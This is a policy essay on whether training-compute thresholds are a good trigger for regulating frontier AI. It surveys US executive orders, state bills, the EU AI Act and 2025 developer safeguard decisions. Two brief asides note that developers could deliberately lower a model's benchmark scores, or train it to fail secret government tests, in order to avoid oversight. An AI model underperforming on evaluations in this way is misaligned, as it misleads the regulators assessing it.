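Society's defences can also change while a model stays the same. In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, published the day after Biden signed the order, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani praised its measures to strengthen likely targets, such as better customer screening by suppliers of synthetic DNA. They thought that controlling dangerous materials might be far more feasible than controlling access to AI. They also argued that tools for finding software flaws have historically helped defenders more than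 attackers, because defenders can fix a product before they ship it. That advantage depends on defenders running the tools and fixing the flaws before attackers can exploit them.

Greater capability can even reduce some risks. Heim and Koessler note that a more capable model may be more accurate and harder to manipulate, and so fail less often. But people also use such a model more widely and rely on it more, so its failures do more damage. Heim and Koessler write that no data show which effect is larger.

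Harm also depends on how many people use a model, which training compute does not measure. Yacine Jernite, who leads policy research at the AI company Hugging Face, told ABC News that widely used products could do harm without triggering a compute threshold. A modest model that sorts millions of job applications could treat more people unfairly than an enormous one used by a few hundred researchers. Heim and Koessler accept much of this. They would address discrimination through rules on how people apply AI, whatever the model's size, and they suggest combining compute with user numbers to catch the most widely used models. But user numbers exist only after release, so officials cannot use them to assess a model beforehand.

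Regulators in some other industries limit risk directly. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The order's threshold of 10^26 operations differs because nobody has calculated how likely a catastrophe becomes at that point. Koessler and colleagues call training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and conclude that a compute threshold should not determine whether a risky activity, such as releasing a model, may go ahead. They would base that decision mainly on what the model can do in tests. Estimates of risk would be better in theory, but they think these are still too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision.

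### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is useful to officials even if capability tests are better measures of danger, because someone has to decide which models to test, and when to start paying attention, before any test results exist. An estimate of training compute is available by then, because a developer needs one to plan its budget.

Heim and Koessler would also let a compute threshold trigger some precautions, such as strong protection against theft, because a thief can steal weights during training, before anyone has tested the model. The company could relax these precautions if it later showed that the model was safe enough.

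Test scores have other drawbacks as a filter. A benchmark may go out of date within a year or two. A developer who wants to escape regulation might also lower a model's score without making the model much less useful, whereas cutting compute usually weakens the model.

Because large training runs are expensive, the threshold also selects few models. An agency with a handful of specialists could closely study the two models that Epoch AI estimated were above 10^26 operations in mid-2025, but would struggle to study all 33 on Epoch AI's list.

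Heim and Koessler use these features to derive a rule for matching duties to measures. A crude measure should trigger only duties that are light and easy to reverse, while burdensome or final decisions should wait for a better measure. A compute threshold should ensure that officials can anticipate developments and that companies spend enough on understanding the risks. In their view, the order mostly followed this rule because it required reports.

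Similar filters are common in other areas of regulation. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before it carries out a full ecological risk assessment. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create for society. Both filters use measures more closely tied to harm than training compute is. A contaminant's concentration determines how much of it an animal absorbs, and a platform's user count shows how many people it can affect. The effect of training compute depends on training methods that change every year.

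A second stage of closer study can clear a harmless model that the filter flags, but it cannot catch a dangerous model below the threshold, because nobody studies that model. Heim and Koessler's defence therefore requires that dangerous general-purpose models below the threshold be rare. In 2024 they thought models below it were "highly unlikely" to pose risks of large-scale harm. Better training methods have since made that harder to assume, and the argument never covered specialised biological tools well.

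The order also lacked most of a second stage, because it did not require companies to run any tests. Heim and Koessler reply that the duty to report "strongly" pushed companies to test their models and protect the weights, because no company wants to look irresponsible to a regulator. That is plausible for a company with a reputation to protect, but officials still had to judge a model from whatever tests its developer had chosen.

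### What each error costs

A threshold can correctly or wrongly include a model, or correctly or wrongly exclude one. The consequences depend on what a company must do when its model passes the threshold. The table compares a reporting duty like the order's with a licence that a company would need before training or releasing a model.

| Model | Under a reporting duty | Under a licence |
|---|---|---|
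| Above the threshold and dangerous | Officials get early notice but cannot stop the model with this power alone | Officials can refuse permission or set conditions |
| Above the threshold but harmless | The company does some paperwork and officials waste some time | A useful model arrives late or not at all |
| Below the threshold but dangerous | Officials get no notice and may have a false picture of the risks | The model needs no permission, and the public may wrongly assume that it is safe |
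| Below the threshold and harmless | No cost | No direct cost, though companies may hold models back to stay here |

BIS estimates that a reporting duty would take 5,000 hours of paperwork a year. If 15 companies shared the work equally, each would spend about 333 hours, so a false alarm would cost a company roughly $67,000 at $200 an hour. If a licence application instead delayed a model by 90 days, and the model would have earned $1 million a day, the delay would cost up to $90 million, more than a thousand times as much.

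A duty is worth imposing on a group of models if

chance that a model is dangerous × harm the duty would avert > cost of the duty per model

Suppose a report on a dangerous model lets officials avert $1 billion of harm, and a licence, which is stronger, averts $5 billion. The report is worthwhile if more than one in 15,000 of the models above the threshold is dangerous, while the licence is worthwhile only if more than one in 56 is. The dollar figures are guesses, but there would still be a gap between the two fractions if the figures changed a lot. A very crude measure can be enough to show that a group of models is worth a few hundred hours of paperwork. In 2023 no models above 10^26 operations existed, so nobody had evidence that one in 56 of them would be dangerous.

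Missing a dangerous model is also worse under a licence, because the country loses a stronger protection. Heim and Koessler recommend a higher threshold for stricter duties, all else equal. This reduces false alarms, the main drawback of a strict rule, but lets a larger number of dangerous models through. Raising the threshold makes sense if nearly all the extra models it exempts are harmless, but much less sense if the number of operations needed for a dangerous ability keeps falling.

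A licence would probably increase the number of misses as well. Narayanan and colleagues predicted that if reporting became burdensome, developers would try to avoid it, leaving one group of very large models and another just below the threshold. The incentive to stay below would be far stronger if crossing the threshold meant waiting for permission. They also opposed licensing, arguing that as training costs fall, a government would need increasingly "draconian" worldwide surveillance to find everyone who could build a given model.

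### One model and many models

Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani doubted that a compute threshold "or any other predetermined criterion" could anticipate how risky an individual model would be. But they thought the reports, taken together, could help the government understand the overall risks.

Compute can be a poor measure of a single model's danger and still be useful as a first filter. Suppose that 5 per cent of models above a threshold are dangerous, compared with 0.5 per cent of those below it. A model above the threshold would be ten times as likely to be dangerous as one below it, but still 95 per cent likely to be harmless. If officials received reports on 40 models above the threshold, they could expect about two to be dangerous. They could also see which tests companies were running, how they protected their weights and whether the test results were getting worse from year to year.

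The argument applies to "any other predetermined criterion" as well as compute. Parameter counts, training budgets and fixed benchmark scores would all fail by the same reasoning, because much of a model's risk depends on what people do with it later. Narayanan and colleagues gave fine-tuning as the obvious example. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, someone else can cheaply produce a version that behaves very differently, and that version would not have to be registered.

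The argument about aggregates is weaker at a threshold of 10^26 operations. So few models were known to exceed it in mid-2025 that officials would have had almost nothing to aggregate, though confidential runs may have added some. A reporting duty meant to reveal trends should cover enough models to show them, which is another reason to pair a light duty with a lower threshold.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that courts might treat a model's training compute as one sign of whether its developer could have foreseen a harm. This use is more demanding because compute would count as evidence about one particular model, the purpose that Narayanan and colleagues think it serves worst. A court could reasonably infer from a very large training run that the developer had the money to test its model thoroughly, but it could infer much less about whether that model was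 likely to cause the harm in question.

### Horowitz and the cure for cancer

Ben Horowitz's objection that curing cancer might take 10^26 operations is about the harm a false alarm can do. If a rule delays such a model by a year, people who would have lived will die. The table above doesn't properly account for that loss because it sorts models only by whether they are dangerous and ignores how much good they would do.

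The objection has little force against the order, which set no limit on training. Horowitz's example also weakens his objection, because a model that understood human biology well enough to cure cancer would probably understand it well enough to be useful for harm. Koessler and colleagues make this point about drug discovery, where the same model might help scientists develop medicines and terrorists develop toxins. Officials would therefore want to hear about such a model, and it is the best case for telling them without stopping the work.

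The objection was stronger against SB 1047, the California bill that also used a threshold of 10^26 operations. The bill's sponsor replied to Horowitz's firm and the start-up investor Y Combinator in a July 2024 open letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024). He pointed out that the bill required no licence and banned no model because of its size. But it did require developers to evaluate a model's safety before release and to be able to shut down a model still in their possession.

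Horowitz's firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), replied a month later. a16z (2024) noted that California's attorney general could seek a penalty of 10 per cent of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, and could ask for the model's deletion. On Jack Clark's estimate of $104 million for a run of 10^26 operations, the penalties would be about $10 million and $31 million. A developer facing them might well delay a useful model. The firm also argued that existing law already prohibits making weapons of mass destruction and carrying out large cyber attacks, so the state should punish bad conduct rather than regulate the technology. But punishment works less well against someone willing to die in an attack, and it comes only after the victims have been harmed.

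The firm's prediction that the bill would soon cover many start-ups was weaker. It cited three models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, that by its account exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations. But in the clause it quoted, that figure applied to the compute used to fine-tune a model the bill already covered, and the three models were not fine-tuned from such a model. The general test required a model both to have used 10^26 operations and to have cost more than $100 million. Falling chip prices would therefore have removed some models from the bill's scope by bringing the cost of a run that size below $100 million.

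The complaint is fairer when applied to the order, which had no cost test. a16z compared compute thresholds to the export controls of the 1990s, which restricted sales of "supercomputers" slower than today's smartphones. Biden had instructed Commerce to update the order's figures, and the comparison is a good reason to ask whether it would have done so in time.

Horowitz also objects on principle. In a later podcast, according to a16z, he recounted telling a Biden official that regulating AI means regulating mathematics. Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. He told ABC News that because training consists of adding and multiplying numbers, counting those steps is one of the simplest ways to assess a model. Aguirre conceded that thresholds do not capture "exactly what we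 want them to capture", but thought this a poor argument for doing nothing. His reply is fair to someone who opposes all regulation, but it does not answer a critic who would prefer a different test.

### What developers found in 2025

When Biden signed the order, no developer had applied stronger safeguards to a model on the grounds that it might give serious help with weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI did so in 2025, after Trump revoked the order. Their decisions allow a rough check on whether the 10^26-operation threshold would have picked out the right models.

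Anthropic went first, with Claude Opus 4 in May. Its *Activating ASL3 protections* describes measures the company had not applied to any earlier model. Separate AI programs checked users' questions and the model's answers, and blocked those that would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights. One limited how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems, so that stealing the very large weight files would take long enough for someone to notice.

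Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed these measures. Its policy calls for stronger protection if a model reaches a set level of capability, or if the company cannot yet show that the model is far enough below that level. Anthropic said it might remove the measures if further tests were reassuring. Heim and Koessler recommend a similar reversible precaution, but theirs is prompted by an operation count instead of worrying capabilities. Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, kept the company's standard safeguards, according to Anthropic.

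In July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs for its user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had placed in its "High" category for biological risk. A model in that category can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT agent system card* that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this and had chosen the category as a precaution. In August it treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way, with the same caveat.

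All three decisions concerned weapons. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that OpenAI did not place the agent in its High category for cyber attacks. The post adds that OpenAI was relying for the first time on its safeguards, and not just on a lack of dangerous abilities, to argue that a system was safe. OpenAI was in effect claiming that risk could be acceptable even if capability might be high.

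The next table sets these three models beside three others that the same companies released in 2025 without the stronger classification.

| Model | Release in 2025 | Stronger safeguards for weapons risk? | Estimated training operations | Likely side of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February | No | about 3 × 10^25 | Below |
| GPT-4.5 | February | No | 3.8 × 10^26 | Above |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May | No | 5 × 10^25 | Below |
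| Claude Opus 4 | May | Yes | 1.5 × 10^26 | Above |
| ChatGPT agent | July | Yes | No figure; related model o3 under about 6 × 10^25 | Below |
| GPT-5 (reasoning version) | August | Yes | 6.6 × 10^25 | Below |

Developers applied stronger safeguards to one of the two models above the threshold and to two of the four below it. On these figures, officials could not have used the 10^26 threshold to predict whether a developer was worried about its model. If the order had still been in force, OpenAI would have had to report GPT-4.5, which it had not classed as High, but not GPT-5, which it had classed as High.

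Of its three models, Anthropic put the stronger safeguards on the one that probably used the most compute, as a defender of thresholds would expect. OpenAI, however, put them on the agent and GPT-5 but not on GPT-4.5, which probably used more compute than either. OpenAI's newer training methods are a likely explanation, since the agent and GPT-5 are reasoning models and GPT-4.5 was not. Release date separates the six models better than compute does, since neither of the February models received the stronger safeguards and three of the four later ones did.

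Six models are far too few to judge the threshold by, especially when the estimates are this uncertain. Correcting a single estimate could make 10^26 look useless or fairly good. The threshold is exactly in the middle of Epoch AI's range for Opus 4 on a logarithmic scale. If Opus 4 was below the threshold, none of the models above it caused concern and three of the five below it did. If Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.5 was right, the only model above the threshold caused concern, compared with two of the five below. The figure for the agent is even less certain, because OpenAI says only that it belongs to the same family as o3, and Epoch AI gives o3 as an example of a model that used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

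The classifications are also imperfect measures of danger. The two companies use different categories, and each decides for itself when to be cautious. According to the LessWrong post, the agent performed about as well as o3 on OpenAI's tests for dangerous abilities, yet OpenAI had not classified o3 as High. A company that tests or publishes less will report fewer worries about an equally dangerous model. Google is hard to add to the comparison because Epoch AI has no compute figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model in the mid-2025 list.

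The six models show that a developer's concern about weapons can arise at or below 10^26 operations. This counts against treating the figure as a floor for danger, even if Opus 4 was above it. The European threshold of 10^25 would probably have covered the three models that prompted stronger safeguards, along with the other three in the table. But someone would have had to examine most of the additional models it covered to find out whether they raised similar concerns.

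## Other ways to decide which models need scrutiny

Officials and legislators have tried several alternatives to a single compute threshold: testing what a model does, adding a financial condition, letting companies argue that a model above the threshold doesn't need scrutiny, and regulating developers instead of models. A rule that requires a model to exceed both 10^26 operations and a certain cost covers fewer models than the compute threshold alone, and it still misses every dangerous model below that threshold. To cover those models, a rule must give them another way to qualify.

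### Capability tests and Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, more than 16 months after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which covers frontier models but has no compute threshold. Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles code-breaking and electronic spying, makes the decision.

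Tests of hacking ability typically give a model some software and score it on whether it can find a flaw and write a program that exploits it. The NSA's version is secret, but any such test measures hacking ability directly, whereas the 10^26 threshold is only a proxy for it. A test can therefore flag a small model that became good at hacking through reinforcement learning and clear a very large one that only forecasts the weather.

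The rest of the scheme is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. Section 3(c) rules out using the scheme to create a compulsory licence.

The definition of a covered model was due by 1 August 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A definition seems to exist, but the government has not published it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that the framework was complete by the deadline. According to people briefed on the document, cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and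 poses national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Axios' later *Scoop* (2026) reports that officials did not let companies scan or photograph the document. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed which models it covers among the things outsiders did not know.

If that account is accurate, the framework differs from the order in an important way. A benchmark score can be a fixed standard, so a model that reaches it continues to meet it. "State-of-the-art" is relative, so a model may no longer qualify a year later even if it can still break into a power company's network.

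The framework also excludes open models, whose release is hardest to undo because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. This exclusion leaves out the best Chinese models. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two families of Chinese open models. The 10^26 threshold did not cover companies training in China either, but it did apply to American open models.

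Testing only for hacking can also miss models that are dangerous in other ways. The think tank IAPS called the focus understandable but questioned whether it would be enough for future models. A model that could help a beginner make a nerve agent might be mediocre at hacking and fall below the NSA's threshold. Biden's definition covered both dangers, but the reporting requirement included no test for either.

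### Why a capability test comes late

Officials can apply a compute threshold before training starts, but they can't test a model until it is finished. If a training run takes 100 days, as Epoch AI assumed for Grok 3, waiting for tests could delay scrutiny by more than three months. In that time, the developer could decide how to protect and use the model without outside advice.

Testing unfinished versions during training would help. The order allows this by letting developers ask about models "under development". But officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, according to Axios. Testing this late makes the results more accurate, because the last stages of training can add a lot of ability, but it leaves little time to act on them. It also doesn't address risks from a company's own use of a model before release.

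Someone still has to choose which models to test. Under Executive Order 14409, developers make that choice by volunteering their models. An agency that wanted to choose for itself could use training compute as a first filter, however good its tests were.

Capability tests also cost more than counting operations, because they require specialists, secure computers and enough effort to draw out abilities that a model does not readily show. A company that delayed a release by the full 30 days could lose far more than it would have spent on BIS's paperwork.

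Secrecy makes this worse for companies that are not involved in the process. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or where the thresholds were. The government has good reasons to hide the test questions, since a developer could train a model to fail them and an enemy could learn what the NSA considers dangerous, but these reasons do not justify hiding the general criteria. A company can check for itself whether a planned run exceeds 10^26 operations, but only the government can tell it whether the NSA's test covers its model.

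The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch errors. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors because they already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. This would keep the test questions secret while letting someone else check them for mistakes.

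Whether the scheme is voluntary is disputed. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public use. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps made the framework "voluntary" in name only. The think tank often criticises Trump, but OpenAI described the government's request publicly, and the controls on Anthropic would have given OpenAI good reason to agree. If the scheme works as a licence, its trigger needs to be more accurate than one for a reporting duty, and outsiders cannot check its accuracy.

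*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, still favors the new approach. It argues that a government benchmark that can measure when a model has become dangerous is a "sturdier foundation" for reviewing models than the 2023 order. If the benchmark is good, that is right about deciding what to do with a model, but the argument is less convincing about finding which models to review.

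### Adding a price or a revenue test

California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, set thresholds for both compute and cost. In its final form, the bill covered a model if training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million. The developer would have calculated the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. The bill also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

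The cost test would have worked like a compute threshold that rises as chips improve. By Jack Clark's estimate, $100 million bought about 10^26 operations in March 2024. If chip performance per dollar improves by 49 per cent a year and rental prices follow, three years later it buys

10^26 × 1.49^3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^26 operations

A developer with a smaller budget would therefore have been exempt even if its training run passed 10^26 operations. This would have protected start-ups as the cost of reaching that threshold fell each year. But as training methods improved, the rule would also have exempted increasingly powerful models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly on the grounds that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones it covered. A cost test cannot bring those models under the rule, because it only adds exemptions.

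After the veto, Carnegie Endowment (2025) found, the most important state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It drops the cost test and defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes by the developer, which settles one of the questions BIS left open in its proposed rule.

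SB 53 requires more of larger companies. Anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a frontier developer and must publish basic information about the model and report serious safety incidents. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. SB 53 uses a money test better than SB 1047 did, because a small company with a very large model still has some duties.

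The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used SB 1047's main test (more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs). It applied to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training such models. It also covered any model that a developer distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost above $5 million.

At Clark's prices, $5 million pays for about 4.8 × 10^24 operations, so the distillation test could have covered a student model trained with about a twentieth of the compute that the main test required. But the teacher had to be a frontier model. The test would not have covered Llama 4 Maverick, because the estimated training compute of its teacher, Behemoth, is below 10^26 operations. A regulator would also have needed to know each student's teacher, which companies do not always disclose.

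Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amended definitions largely follow SB 53, including the 10^26 threshold and the $500 million revenue test, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Using the same definitions in both states saves companies work, but it also leaves the same models outside both laws. OpenAI's revenue makes it a large frontier developer in either state, yet GPT-5 would not be a frontier model under SB 53 if Epoch AI's estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 operations is right.

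### The European presumption

If training a general-purpose model took more than 10^25 operations, Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that the model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in the "systemic risk" class.

A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the compute threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception and does not pose systemic risks despite its size, but the burden is on the company, and the Commission can reject the argument. This gives officials early warning without requiring them to assume that every model above the threshold is dangerous. The developer of a weather model, for example, would have a good argument for an exception, if the model counted as general-purpose at all.

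The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, an alternative that the American rules lack. It can consider the model's size and training data, its test results, the number of people using it, and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This might matter for a model like DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which almost matched GPT-5 on Epoch AI's capability index with estimated training compute three per cent below the European threshold. The presumption would not apply, but the Commission could still designate the model because of what it can do.

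This flexibility makes more work for officials, who must find models below the threshold, gather evidence about them and defend their decisions against companies with strong legal teams. By the time they finish, a model may have been on the market for months. Companies also have less certainty, because the heavier duties may still apply to a model that stays under 10^25 operations.

The Commission has a clearer rule than American drafters for small firms that fine-tune someone else's very large model. Under its 2025 guidelines, such a firm takes on the duties of a provider only if its changes use more than a third of the original compute, or about 6.7 × 10^25 operations for a model that took 2 × 10^26 to train. SB 53 is much less clear about whether the firm has "trained" a frontier model.

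### Who can change the number

Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the Act's compute threshold when necessary, in light of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission can raise or lower it without a new law. Biden's order gave the Commerce Department a similar power, which it never used.

American legislators have mostly been less willing to delegate. Under SB 53, California's technology department can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, which makes the decision. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the department must consider, including whether the test is simple and whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply. Both considerations favour compute thresholds over capability tests.

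The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill in Congress, would define an advanced system by 10^26 operations alone. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. An earlier bill, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), would have had the commerce secretary recommend changes to Congress at least every two years. It would have covered only models that exceeded 10^26 operations and were either general-purpose or designed for biology, chemistry, nuclear work or hacking. These conditions would have excluded the weather model, but also MegaSyn, whose training compute was far too small.

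These limits keep an agency from quietly extending a law to thousands of companies. They also make the number likely to be out of date, because Congress often takes years to pass a bill and the compute needed for a given ability may fall by a factor of three or more in one year.

### Regulating the developer

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, that rules should focus on the large companies developing the most powerful AI instead of trying to define dangerous models. Such rules could apply to any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research and development each year.

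One reason to use a spending test is that a company's total spending may reveal more than the compute used to train any single model. Such a test would have covered OpenAI whether it released GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, though GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 but more research. It would also cover models that a company keeps for its own use.

Many of the precautions that governments want apply to the company rather than to a particular model, such as guarding weights, vetting staff, protecting whistleblowers and deciding who can approve a release. Bank regulators similarly examine how a bank manages its risks as a whole, as well as individual loans. A company can also predict its annual spending at least as easily as its training compute, and its accountants already keep the records.

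The drawback is that a small developer can build a dangerous model. At Clark's 2024 prices, a run the size of V4-Pro's would cost about $10 million. DeepSeek surely spent far more on research and staff, but a later developer could copy its published methods and skip much of the research. The approach suits biology even less, because universities and non-profits build many of the leading biological models. A company's size also doesn't help officials decide which of its models to examine first.

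LawAI describes an arrangement in which Congress writes a general definition and an agency updates its technical details. This answers part of the case for developer-based rules, because a model-based definition could then keep up with changes in training methods. But it works only if the agency updates the details, which Commerce did not do under Biden's order. The need for company-wide precautions would also still be a reason to look at the developer, even if the definition of a model were perfect.

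Legislators have combined company size with a compute threshold. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, a company's size matters only once it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations.

### The Treasury's rule on investment in China

The Treasury's outbound investment rule, which took effect on 2 January 2025, uses more compute thresholds than any of these laws. It restricts American investment in Chinese companies, including those in Hong Kong and Macau, that develop certain technologies. Americans may not invest in such a company if it is developing an AI system trained with more than 10^25 operations, and they must notify the Treasury if the system is trained with more than 10^23.

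The Treasury kept a separate threshold for biological sequence data but set it at 10^24 operations, ten times the figure in Biden's order. It prohibits the investment above that level. The Treasury's general threshold is ten times its biological one, compared with a thousand times in the order.

Some existing models exceed these thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that three Chinese models, GLM-4-Plus, Doubao-pro and Pangu Ultra, each took more than 10^25 operations to train. xTrimoPGLM-100B, the protein model that Epoch AI found above the order's biological threshold, took about 6 × 10^23. An American could invest in a company developing a model of that size but would have to notify the Treasury.

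The rule also prohibits investment in a company developing AI of any size for military, intelligence or mass surveillance purposes. Either compute or purpose can trigger the prohibition, so it can cover a small model that guides missiles. However, the purpose test depends on what the developer intends, which companies can conceal. Investors must make reasonable inquiries about both compute and purpose. Like researchers who estimate undisclosed training runs, they may have to work without information the company hasn't disclosed, but they can at least demand answers before investing.

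Congress wrote the restrictions into law in December 2025 and told the Treasury to issue new regulations.

### The bills before Congress in 2026

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues from both parties on 23 July 2026, keeps the 10^26 threshold and adds spending to revenue. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) creates three levels:

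| Level | Test | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI in the past three years | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risk, with a yearly audit |
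| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI in the past three years | Hire a licensed outside body to assess whether its precautions are adequate |

Because the second level counts spending, it covers some companies that SB 53 treats as small. A company that spent $2 billion on AI and earned $60 million over three years would qualify, though its revenue is far below California's threshold of $500 million a year. A laboratory with $2 billion from investors and nothing to sell would not qualify, because it must pass both the spending and revenue tests.

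The bill's strongest power depends on a judgement about a particular model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the commerce secretary could suspend a frontier model's development or use after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An order would expire after 45 or 90 days, and the developer could challenge it in court. This follows Heim and Koessler's advice to base light duties on compute and drastic ones on better evidence. But the power covers only frontier models, so the secretary could not use it against a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, even if that model were dangerous.

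The new under secretary for AI security would have to update the threshold to the level that best covers the models presenting catastrophic risk, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, yet the bill allows the under secretary only to raise it. If dangerous models appeared below 10^26 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

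The July text would also have stopped states from imposing new duties of the same kind, and Trahan's office named SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the bill's targets. Trahan has since revised the bill. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the new version sets no binding federal safety standards and would not override stronger state laws.

The same article describes two proposals with stronger powers. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause. This draft is probably the legislation described in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). It is unclear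 whether either proposal uses a compute threshold. The choice of trigger matters most for the MONITOR Act, because an approval requirement delays the release of every harmless model it covers.

| Rule or proposal | Trigger | Number | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Training compute, until Commerce set its own conditions | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological sequence models | Revoked in January 2025 |
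| Executive Order 14409 | Test of hacking ability | Classified | In force, but voluntary |
| California SB 1047 | Compute and cost | 10^26 operations and $100 million, or 3 × 10^25 and $10 million for fine-tuning a covered model | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Compute, with more duties for large companies | 10^26 operations; $500 million in yearly revenue | In force since January 2026 |
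| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Compute, with more duties for large companies | 10^26 operations; $500 million in yearly revenue | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | High-impact capabilities, presumed from compute, or designation by the Commission | 10^25 operations | In force; Commission can impose fines since August 2026 |
| Treasury outbound investment rule | Compute or intended use | Ban above 10^25 operations, or 10^24 for biological sequence data; notice above 10^23 | In effect since January 2025; Congress has ordered new regulations |
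| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Compute | 10^26 operations | Introduced in 2025, not law |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Compute, with more duties as revenue and AI spending rise | 10^26 operations; $50 million and $1 billion; $5 billion and $10 billion | Not law; since revised |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | Unconfirmed | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Discussion draft |
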